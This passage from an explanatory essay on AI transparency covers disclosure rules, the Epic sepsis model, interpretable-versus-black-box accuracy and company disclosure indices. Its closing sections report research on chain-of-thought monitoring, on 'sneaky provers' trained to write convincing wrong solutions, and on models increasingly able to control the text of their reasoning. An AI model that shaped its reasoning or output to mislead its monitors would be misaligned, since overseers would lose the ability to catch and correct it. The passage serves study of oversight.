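| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Company explains an automated decision to the affected person | Yes | Already |

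The people with the clearest rights to an explanation can thus contest a decision but can't repair the system. Developers can repair it, but the reports they receive don't have to include anyone's reasons for thinking the system went wrong. Regulators can demand explanations in some cases, because the July amendment allows the AI Office to order companies it supervises to explain their systems and give it access to them. That power doesn't extend to medical devices.

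### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model is an example of how a poor tool can spread when a developer gives hospitals performance claims but little information comes back from them. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American supplier of electronic medical records, offered hospitals a model that warned clinicians when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the model.

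Epic's information sheet reports an AUC of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Guessing would score 50%. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and got 63%.

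Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, their results work out as follows for every 1,000 stays:

| | Stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 66 |
| Model raised an alert | 181 |
| Alert was correct | 22 |
| Patient developed sepsis without an alert | 44 |

Clinicians would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed two thirds of the cases.

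Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the gap between the two sets of results seems to come from what each side counted as sepsis and when. Wong and colleagues ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, since a warning is of little use by then. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone gave an imprecise definition that wasn't meaningful to patients or hospitals. So Epic's figures could be correct and still mislead a hospital that assumed they measured early warning.

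The fault was also hard to see from the ward, where a clinician would see a single missed case or dismiss a single false alarm. The pattern became clear only when researchers analysed nearly 40,000 records using their own definition of sepsis. They complained that the growth of proprietary models had produced confidential performance documents that nobody had peer-reviewed.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, 17 months after the study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the changes. The first version computed a weighted sum of features, with the same weights at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, trains on each hospital's data, and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. These changes closely address the main criticisms.

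The new version seems better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. We shouldn't compare these directly with Michigan's 0.63, because the patients and methods differed. Results for the first version had also ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* has since reported that the first version did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

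The updated model still raises many false alarms, and its performance still differs a lot between institutions. When every hospital ran the same weights, a fault at Michigan was evidence about the model everywhere. Local training now gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a fault report from one may be weak evidence about the others, and Epic can't describe them all with one set of figures. The validation study recommends that each hospital test its own version.

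### The American disclosure rule

A US rule known as HTI-1 is aimed at this kind of gap. It applies to software that the federal health department certifies. Such software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Developers that supply predictive tools as part of certified software must disclose "source attributes" for each tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among these the tool's output, its intended use, the uses it isn't meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

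The rule goes further than Article 13 in one respect, because it requires the software to give users themselves access to a plain-language description of the model. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert could look up what the model is for and what data it learned from. But the description covers the model in general and doesn't explain why a particular patient triggered an alert.

The government now wants to withdraw the requirement. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposal, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would drop the source attributes for AI, which officials call the "model card" requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page still listed HTI-5 as a proposed rule in late August 2026, so the disclosure requirement was still in force then.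 ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the requirement would end as soon as a final rule took effect.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some merit, since busy clinicians may seldom open a model card. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, which most people don't read at every meal. But the most important readers may be the hospital staff who decide whether to buy a tool and how to test it, and a test of usefulness at the bedside would miss the benefit to them. Before the Michigan study, they could have learned a good deal from a clear statement of how Epic defined sepsis.

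### Aviation's separate explanations

Aviation has the most developed design for giving different people different explanations, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out in a concept paper in March 2024. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. It divides this capability into two parts.

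| | Development and post-operational explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other users |
| Purpose | Link outputs to inputs, find errors and bias, support certification, investigate accidents | Understand and anticipate the system, judge whether its decision is appropriate |
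| What people receive | Detailed accounts of the model or an output, and recorded data | Brief information suited to the task and the time available |

The split between audiences would suit the X-ray classifier, whose heat map was useful to the developer but not to the radiologist. EASA lets a company use the same technical method for both audiences, but it must work out each audience's needs separately.

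The company applying for approval must identify which engineers and investigators need explanations and why, and document the methods it will use. The system must indicate the level of confidence in its output and monitor whether its inputs stay within the range for which the company has shown that it works. An X-ray classifier that monitored its inputs in this way might have warned the Indiana hospital that its images were unlike those in the training data.

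The company must also provide a way of recording what the system did, for three different uses:

1. The airline or other operator uses the data to monitor its own safety, much as airlines already monitor flight data.
2. The company that holds the approval uses data from daily operation to look for unexpected behaviour, including gradual changes in the inputs.
3. Official investigators use the data to reconstruct an accident. An airborne system needs a crash-resistant recorder, and the data may have to include voices or images that show where cooperation between the crew and the system broke down.

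Whoever monitors safety must get timely and complete access to the data, along with the tools to make it readable. This access provides the detail that fault reports often lack. A hospital might tell its vendor only that the scores seem wrong, but an airline can include a record of what the system received and did.

Explanations for pilots and controllers must be clear, and they are relevant only if they help the person assess whether the system's decision is appropriate. This resembles Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. A system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering it affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and EASA expects systems that collaborate closely with people to revise their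 picture of the situation when the user asks, so part of the exchange between person and system is also two-way.

The design is weakest on faithfulness. EASA requires the company to ensure that explanations are valid, but the 2024 paper suggests no way of doing so. Its examples of methods for explaining an output include saliency maps, heat maps that sometimes change little when researchers randomise a network's weights. The agency presents them as illustrations and expects better methods to emerge. It also intends to keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions at first.

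None of this is binding yet. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds techniques, including reinforcement learning, and covers advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. EASA had noted in the 2024 paper that a fully autonomous system needs no operational explanations because nobody is there to receive them. Only engineers and investigators could then check the system's reasons.

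Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, legislators told the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in aviation rules. These requirements cover design and instructions for use, but not the reporting duties in Articles 26, 72 and 73. For machinery, by contrast, the July amendment requires the Commission to carry over Articles 72 and 73 as well.

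Aviation can perhaps do without them because it already has a reporting law, Regulation 376/2014. Pilots, controllers and engineers must report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours. Their organisations must analyse the reports, send the authority preliminary results within 30 days if they find a real or potential safety risk, and in principle finish within three months. They must also tell staff about any follow-up action they take. A pilot who reports a fault can therefore expect to hear what came of it, but the radiologist has no such guarantee under the AI Act.

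### Do reports change systems?

There is little evidence on how these exchanges work in practice. The AI Act's channels for fault reports have hardly begun to operate, and few of the learned systems that EASA has in mind are in service. PEIRS, the laboratory tool, did change when its pathologist objected, but no vendor had to act.

The second version of Epic's model is the best example here of a developer changing a model after outside criticism. The timing and content of the changes suggest that the criticism influenced them, though Epic might have updated the model anyway. The criticism reached Epic through a medical journal and the national press, not a confidential reporting system.

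In 2018, researchers published an audit showing that face analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, to between about 2% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

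Amazon and Kairos weren't tested in the first round, so they may have been improving too. But they could have read the published audit, and it apparently hadn't been enough for them to catch up with the companies it named. Being named in public seems to have mattered more than the information itself. Article 73 requires incident reports to go to the authorities but doesn't require anyone to publish them, so those reports won't create the same public pressure unless the authorities add it.

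## Must a transparent system perform worse?

Fault reports matter most when nobody can find a model's faults by reading it. A developer could avoid part of this problem by building an inherently interpretable model, but developers often object that it would perform worse. Companies may also have commercial reasons to prefer models that nobody can read. Whether an interpretable model actually performs worse depends heavily on the kind of data.

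The best-known picture of the trade-off is a chart that DARPA, the American military research agency, included when it invited proposals for its Explainable AI programme. The chart plots accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued more carefully that some objections to black boxes (models that people can't read) would rule out any system able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. He also pointed out that a very deep decision tree, or a linear model with a huge number of inputs, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

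### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the trade-off is often imaginary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that DARPA's chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that anyone could draw it fairly, since comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network shows little about what modern readable models can do.

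Her own claim is limited mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something recognisable, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. For such data, she says, complex models and much simpler ones often do not differ significantly in accuracy.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS learned a rival model from data on Broward County, Florida, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person

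- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; or
- has more than three previous offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. The two models had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it seems. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The example therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate than three rules, but not that three rules can match the best complex model. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

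Simple models that need fewer inputs also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that tests on clean data don't measure. If people make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

Rudin came to this view partly through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is only one project, described by someone who worked on it, but comparisons on fixed datasets don't measure this benefit.

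Such comparisons can also make a black box look better than it is, because shortcuts can raise its test score. The sugar beet network, for example, scored higher on ordinary test images before it learned to ignore the gel.

### Is there a simple model among the accurate ones?

Rudin and others also have a general reason to expect accurate readable models, based on the Rashomon effect. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let f* be the most accurate model available. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

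L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If many different models belong to this set, at least one of them is probably simple.

Suppose that one in every 100,000 possible models belongs to the set, and that a million of the possible models are simple enough to read. If a simple model is as likely to be accurate as any other, the chance that at least one simple model belongs to the set is

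1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000

which is more than 99.99%. If only one model in a billion is accurate enough, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

The argument therefore holds only if the Rashomon set is large. A large set is more likely when the outcome depends partly on chance. Nobody can know for certain whether a borrower will lose her job next year, and this limits how accurate any model can be. If the best possible model is right 70% of the time, many crude ones may reach 69%. Crude models are less likely to come this close when a task has a definite answer and the best models are nearly always right, as with recognising a dog in a photograph.

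The argument also requires the simple models to be of different kinds, because similar models could all miss the same pattern. Suppose a disease is present when exactly one of two tests is positive, and all four combinations of results are equally common. A scoring sheet that adds points for each test can classify at most three of the combinations correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. A small decision tree that checks both tests can classify all four correctly.

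A tree can fail in a similar way. Suppose there are 20 tests, and the disease is present when an odd number of them are positive. If all combinations are equally common, a tree that leaves out even one test does no better than chance, and a complete tree needs more than a million end points. Yet a person can state the rule in one sentence. So if no small tree is accurate, a tree may just be the wrong way to write the rule down.

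Even if a simple accurate model exists, someone has to find it. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule to its list only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute, although the general problem remains computationally hard.

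A model can also be simple and accurate but unsuitable for its task. The rule "Flag the patient if the scanner's marker is present" is simple and 90% accurate at hospital A. Its only advantage over a neural network that does the same thing is that a radiologist would immediately see the problem.

### The evidence from tables

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested readable models on 216 real datasets. They used nine methods on 137 regression problems, where the model predicts a number such as a price, and seven on 79 classification problems with two possible answers. They count these as 16 methods, although four appear in both groups.

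In regression, the choice of readable model mattered a lot. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression did best overall, while ordinary linear models were among the worst. Explainable boosting machines are generalised additive models built from many small trees, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of features. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. A developer who tried only a linear model could easily overestimate how much accuracy they must give up for readability.

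In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly last, but the other methods' scores overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Billa and colleagues could often use a regression dataset's characteristics to predict which method would do better. They couldn't do this reliably for classification, so they advise developers to try several methods.

The study included no black boxes, so it can't show what a developer gives up by choosing a readable model. But its results suggest that simplicity can reduce accuracy. Symbolic regression ranked lower on datasets with many examples, and giving it three times as long to search made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that it choose short formulas. A large dataset can support finer distinctions than a short formula can express.

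They also describe an "interpretability tax" in training time. One method, which searches for the smallest accurate decision tree, took about 100 times as long as the usual way of building trees, but its trees were much smaller and predicted about as well. Each method's final training was limited to five minutes on a single processor core, so a hospital that retrains a model once a year would hardly notice the extra time. It would matter more to a company that retrains constantly or has very large datasets.

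In direct comparisons, the gap between transparent models and black boxes is often small. According to Billa and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues found that black boxes did best on 14 of 20 datasets, but the strongest readable models, especially additive ones, were close behind. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) gives scores for seven datasets, with a plain neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees as the black boxes. The table shows F1 averaged over the possible answers.

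| What the model predicts (number of examples) | Best black box | Better of logistic regression and a single decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower is a good risk (1,000) | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Whether a bank customer will leave (10,000) | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 (48,842) | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Whether an email is spam (4,601) | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
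| How acceptable a car is (1,728) | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| The type of forest on a piece of land (581,012) | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| The phase of a gesture (9,873) | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |

The simple models nearly match the black boxes on the data about borrowers and bank customers. With only 1,000 borrowers, chance could account for a difference of 0.015. The simple models do much worse on the forest data, which has far more examples, and on the gesture data, where the columns are movement measurements that probably mean little individually. Readable models may lose less accuracy than the table shows, because it leaves out explainable boosting machines.

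XNNTab, the researchers' own model, closes most of the gap, but it is less readable than they suggest. It trains a neural network, uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity of the last hidden layer into features, and predicts from a weighted sum of those features. A separate program searches for a rule to describe each feature. In the income data, one rule is that the person is unmarried, aged 37 or under and below a certain level of education. This rule covers only 61% of the people who strongly activate the feature.

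Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and not always complete. On average, 19 features are active for each borrower, so a loan officer would have to weigh many rules for each decision. The scores are better evidence that a partly readable network can compete than that a fully readable one can.

Developers can also choose how much readability to give up. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with data on bicycle rentals. On working days, rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they peak once, around midday. A plain additive model has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns. A model with terms for pairs of features can separate them, but it spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and seven surfaces,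 so nobody can see that effect on one chart.

The proposed model uses separate curves for working days and days off, which closed 83% of the accuracy gap between the plain additive model and the model that uses pairs. Across 24 datasets, the new type of model never performed worse than a plain additive model, and on more than half it matched or beat a strong model with pairs. It typically needed about eight extra curves. In a study, 25 people also answered questions more accurately from its charts than from charts of pairs. Some of the trade-off between readability and accuracy therefore seems to come from how researchers have designed readable models so far.

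### Why images are harder

A column in a table means the same thing in every row. Seet and colleagues point out that the columns also have no natural order, so swapping two of them loses no information. This is why models that treat each feature separately can compete on tables. By contrast, the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next, and means little without its neighbours.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, but argues that developers can make a network readable in some ways without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, says that researchers have done this with many techniques, even on the most challenging image benchmarks. In one approach, the network classifies an image by how closely its parts resemble parts of stored training images. If such a network flagged a patient's X-ray because its corner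 resembled the corner of an earlier one, the radiologist would see that something was wrong.

She still couldn't read how the network decides that two patches are alike, because that part is an ordinary neural network. The Moorfields eye system has the same limitation because its readable map sits between two unreadable networks. These results suggest that including a readable step may reduce accuracy only slightly, but they don't show that a classifier that is readable at every step from pixels to diagnosis can match a deep network.

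### Language models with few connections

Researchers at OpenAI have made small language models readable in much finer detail. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a computation across many units, which discourages superposition.

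The researchers used 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could still do the task when the activity of everything else was fixed at its average. To succeed, a circuit had to give the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall.

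The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value from there.
3. The copied value makes the model favour the matching closing mark.

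When Gao and colleagues disabled only the units in a circuit, the model became much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They also used a circuit to predict a fault. One model detects when text is inside a nested list (a list within a list) by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Most tools in the earlier experiments could only confirm a fault that someone already suspected, but here the researchers learned what to test by reading the model.

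Gao and colleagues estimate that readable, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Better engineering could reduce this gap somewhat, since many units currently stop working during training. But the researchers think that sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and that it is infeasible to use their method to build a readable model as capable as the best current models.

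Setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size more readable but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both readability and capability. The researchers have not yet managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Even these small models are not completely readable. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. In more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread over several units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in an ordinary model. This strengthens the evidence that sparse models are readable, but it doesn't make them more efficient.

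Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into the activity of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest applying this method to a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. But a sparse model used this way is another substitute, and it could work differently from the model it is meant to explain.

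### What the choice means in practice

A bank that uses a table of meaningful columns to predict whether borrowers will repay can often choose a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would gain from a model that its loan officers can't read.

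Transparent systems do measurably worse on some larger tables and on data such as the gesture recordings, and even a small gap can matter. An error rate one percentage point higher means 1,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions, and in medicine some of these could harm patients, as London warns. But a hospital should measure the gap on patients from somewhere other than where the developer collected the training data. If the black box is more accurate only because it relies on a shortcut, its lead may disappear there.

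A developer can probably make one stage of an X-ray system readable without losing much accuracy, but nobody seems to have shown this for the whole path from image to diagnosis. The gap is widest for general-purpose language models. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a fully readable one that matches a leading commercial model.

A hospital that needs a language model can still limit what the model does. For a drug dose, the model could find the patient's weight and kidney function in the notes and quote the lines where they appear, and a published formula could then give the dose. The pharmacist couldn't see how the model found the numbers, but she could check them against the quoted lines and verify every step of the calculation.

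## Why does pressure for performance tend to displace transparency?

A bank could often use a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy, yet it may still buy one that nobody can read. Vendors advertise accuracy, and a higher figure helps them win the contract. The harm from opacity comes later, perhaps when a fault takes months to find, and it falls mainly on loan officers, applicants and regulators, who had no say in the purchase.

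Suppose the X-ray vendor could make its classifier readable for an extra €200,000. Let p be the chance that the classifier has a serious hidden fault, r the chance that readability would reveal the fault in time, and D the damage it would otherwise do. The parties as a group gain from the readable version if

p × r × D > €200,000

If p is 10%, r is 50% and D is €5 million, the expected saving is €250,000, which is more than the €200,000 cost. But the vendor counts only the damage it would have to pay for itself. If hospitals, patients and insurers bear 95% of the damage, the vendor's expected saving is only €12,500. It would also lose sales if the readable version scored slightly lower when hospitals compared products.

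The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers shift their effort to that part. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Their argument applies to transparency only where transparency competes with performance for time, money or computing power. It often does, since an engineer writing a datasheet isn't improving the model. But Rudin's team improved its predictions about New York's electrical grid by reading its models, so the two don't always compete.

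Secrecy can also be profitable in itself, because a company that describes its data and methods makes them easier for rivals to copy.

If the incentive argument is right, transparency should be scarce where people reward only performance, and it should recover where someone starts to reward transparency.

### What influential papers value

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Half were from around 2008 and half from around 2018. The researchers recorded which values each paper used to justify its project or praise its results. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, and generalisation (working on new data) in 89%. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Values related to users' rights were rare.

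Performance in these papers usually meant average accuracy on an existing dataset. A pneumonia classifier that used the scanner's marker would do well by that measure.

The study shows what researchers expected their readers to admire, but not that performance displaced transparency. A paper about a faster training method may have no reason to discuss whether patients can understand a diagnosis. The sample consists of heavily cited papers, so it may tell us more about which work becomes influential than about what most researchers care about. Its most recent papers are now old, and research on explanation has grown a great deal since. Birhane and colleagues found that the influential papers' ties to technology companies had become closer over the decade. Commercial pressure could influence research through those ties, but they didn't test whether the ties changed the papers' values.

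### What companies disclose

Companies publish test scores more readily than the information people need to interpret them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models out of 100 on how much they disclosed. The developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used to train their models, and how people use the models and with what effects. They tended to report their models' capabilities, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A buyer comparing two models' scores may therefore not know whether either model was trained on those questions.

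The average score rose sharply in the index's second edition and fell back in its third.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched for public information on 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, which could include unpublished information |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for information on the other six |

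The rise in the average score in 2024 and its fall in 2025 don't establish that transparency improved and then collapsed as competition grew, because the method changed each time. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies directly, which led them to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. In 2025 Wan and colleagues revised the questions and added new ones about data acquisition, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Companies disclose little about some of these subjects, so the average could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive. For example, replacing 15 questions that companies answer 60% of the time with 15 that they answer 10% of the time would lower the average by 7.5 points.

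The choice of companies matters too. The 2025 edition was the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14.

Comparing each company's scores across the two years is more informative. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5 and Google by 6, which the new questions could easily explain. OpenAI fell by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, so part of its fall may reflect limits on what the researchers could find. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their falls are harder to attribute to the change in method. The clearest case of a company disclosing less is AI21 Labs, although it was still among the three highest scorers. It disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of questions can't explain.

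Even a real decline could have other causes. A company that lists its training data may invite copyright claims, and Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also argue that the wide range of scores reflects how each company prioritizes transparency more than industry-wide pressure. This counts against a version of the incentive argument in which every company faces the same pressure and responds the same way. Wan and colleagues still see incentives affecting five large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), which all scored close to the middle, perhaps because they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

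Companies do sometimes disclose information that could help their rivals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI published figures that developers normally keep secret. They give each base model's log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower figure means better prediction. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

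OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures help competitors judge the company's position. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this, and he proposed that developers agree on limits based on such figures. The disclosure also advertised OpenAI's progress, so it probably hurt the company less than publishing its training data would have.

### When training rewards only the answer

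A developer can create the same imbalance during training by rewarding a model for correct answers and ignoring whether anyone can follow its working. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They use "legibility" to mean how clear and easy to check a solution is.

Researchers trained a language model on school maths problems, rewarding it only when its final answer was right. The model got more answers right, but its written solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions written after heavy training as on earlier ones.

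More human misjudgments could cancel a model's gain in accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 600 of 1,000 problems and people misjudge 15% of both its correct and its wrong solutions. They accept 60 of the 400 wrong solutions and reject 90 of the 600 correct ones. After more training, the model solves 800 problems, but people misjudge 30% of its solutions. They still accept 60 wrong solutions, because they now miss 30% of 200 mistakes instead of 15% of 400, and they reject 240 correct ones.

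To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between three models and repeated it over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier.
3. A sneaky prover earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but still convince it.
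4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the next round begins.

Over the rounds, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged them during training. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training can produce work that is convincing and wrong. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

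This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the surveys of papers and companies, because the researchers changed the reward and observed the effect on the solutions. But it covers one kind of problem, and training with the game requires known correct answers, which a hospital that wanted legible reasoning about difficult diagnoses might not have.

### What the newest models write down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people might lose the ability to read models' chains of thought as a way of overseeing them, and asked developers to consider this in design decisions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. These monitors are usually other language models that read an agent's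 actions, its reasoning or both.

Models have needed to write their reasoning down partly because of how they are built. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Korbak and colleagues point out that a long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. A model with 60 layers could perform at most 60 steps in a row, one per layer, before writing a token. A design called recurrent depth raises this limit by running some layers repeatedly. If the model ran 40 of its layers five times and the other 20 once, it could perform 220 steps before writing a token.

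OpenAI still took a favourable view in March 2026. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. If models can't easily shape this text, it is more likely to show how they are working. Current frontier models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI presumably no longer counted as current. The models followed such instructions far more often in their final answers, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

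Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one small model's score by more than 90%. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

These low rates soon rose. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports figures that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026. With about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%.

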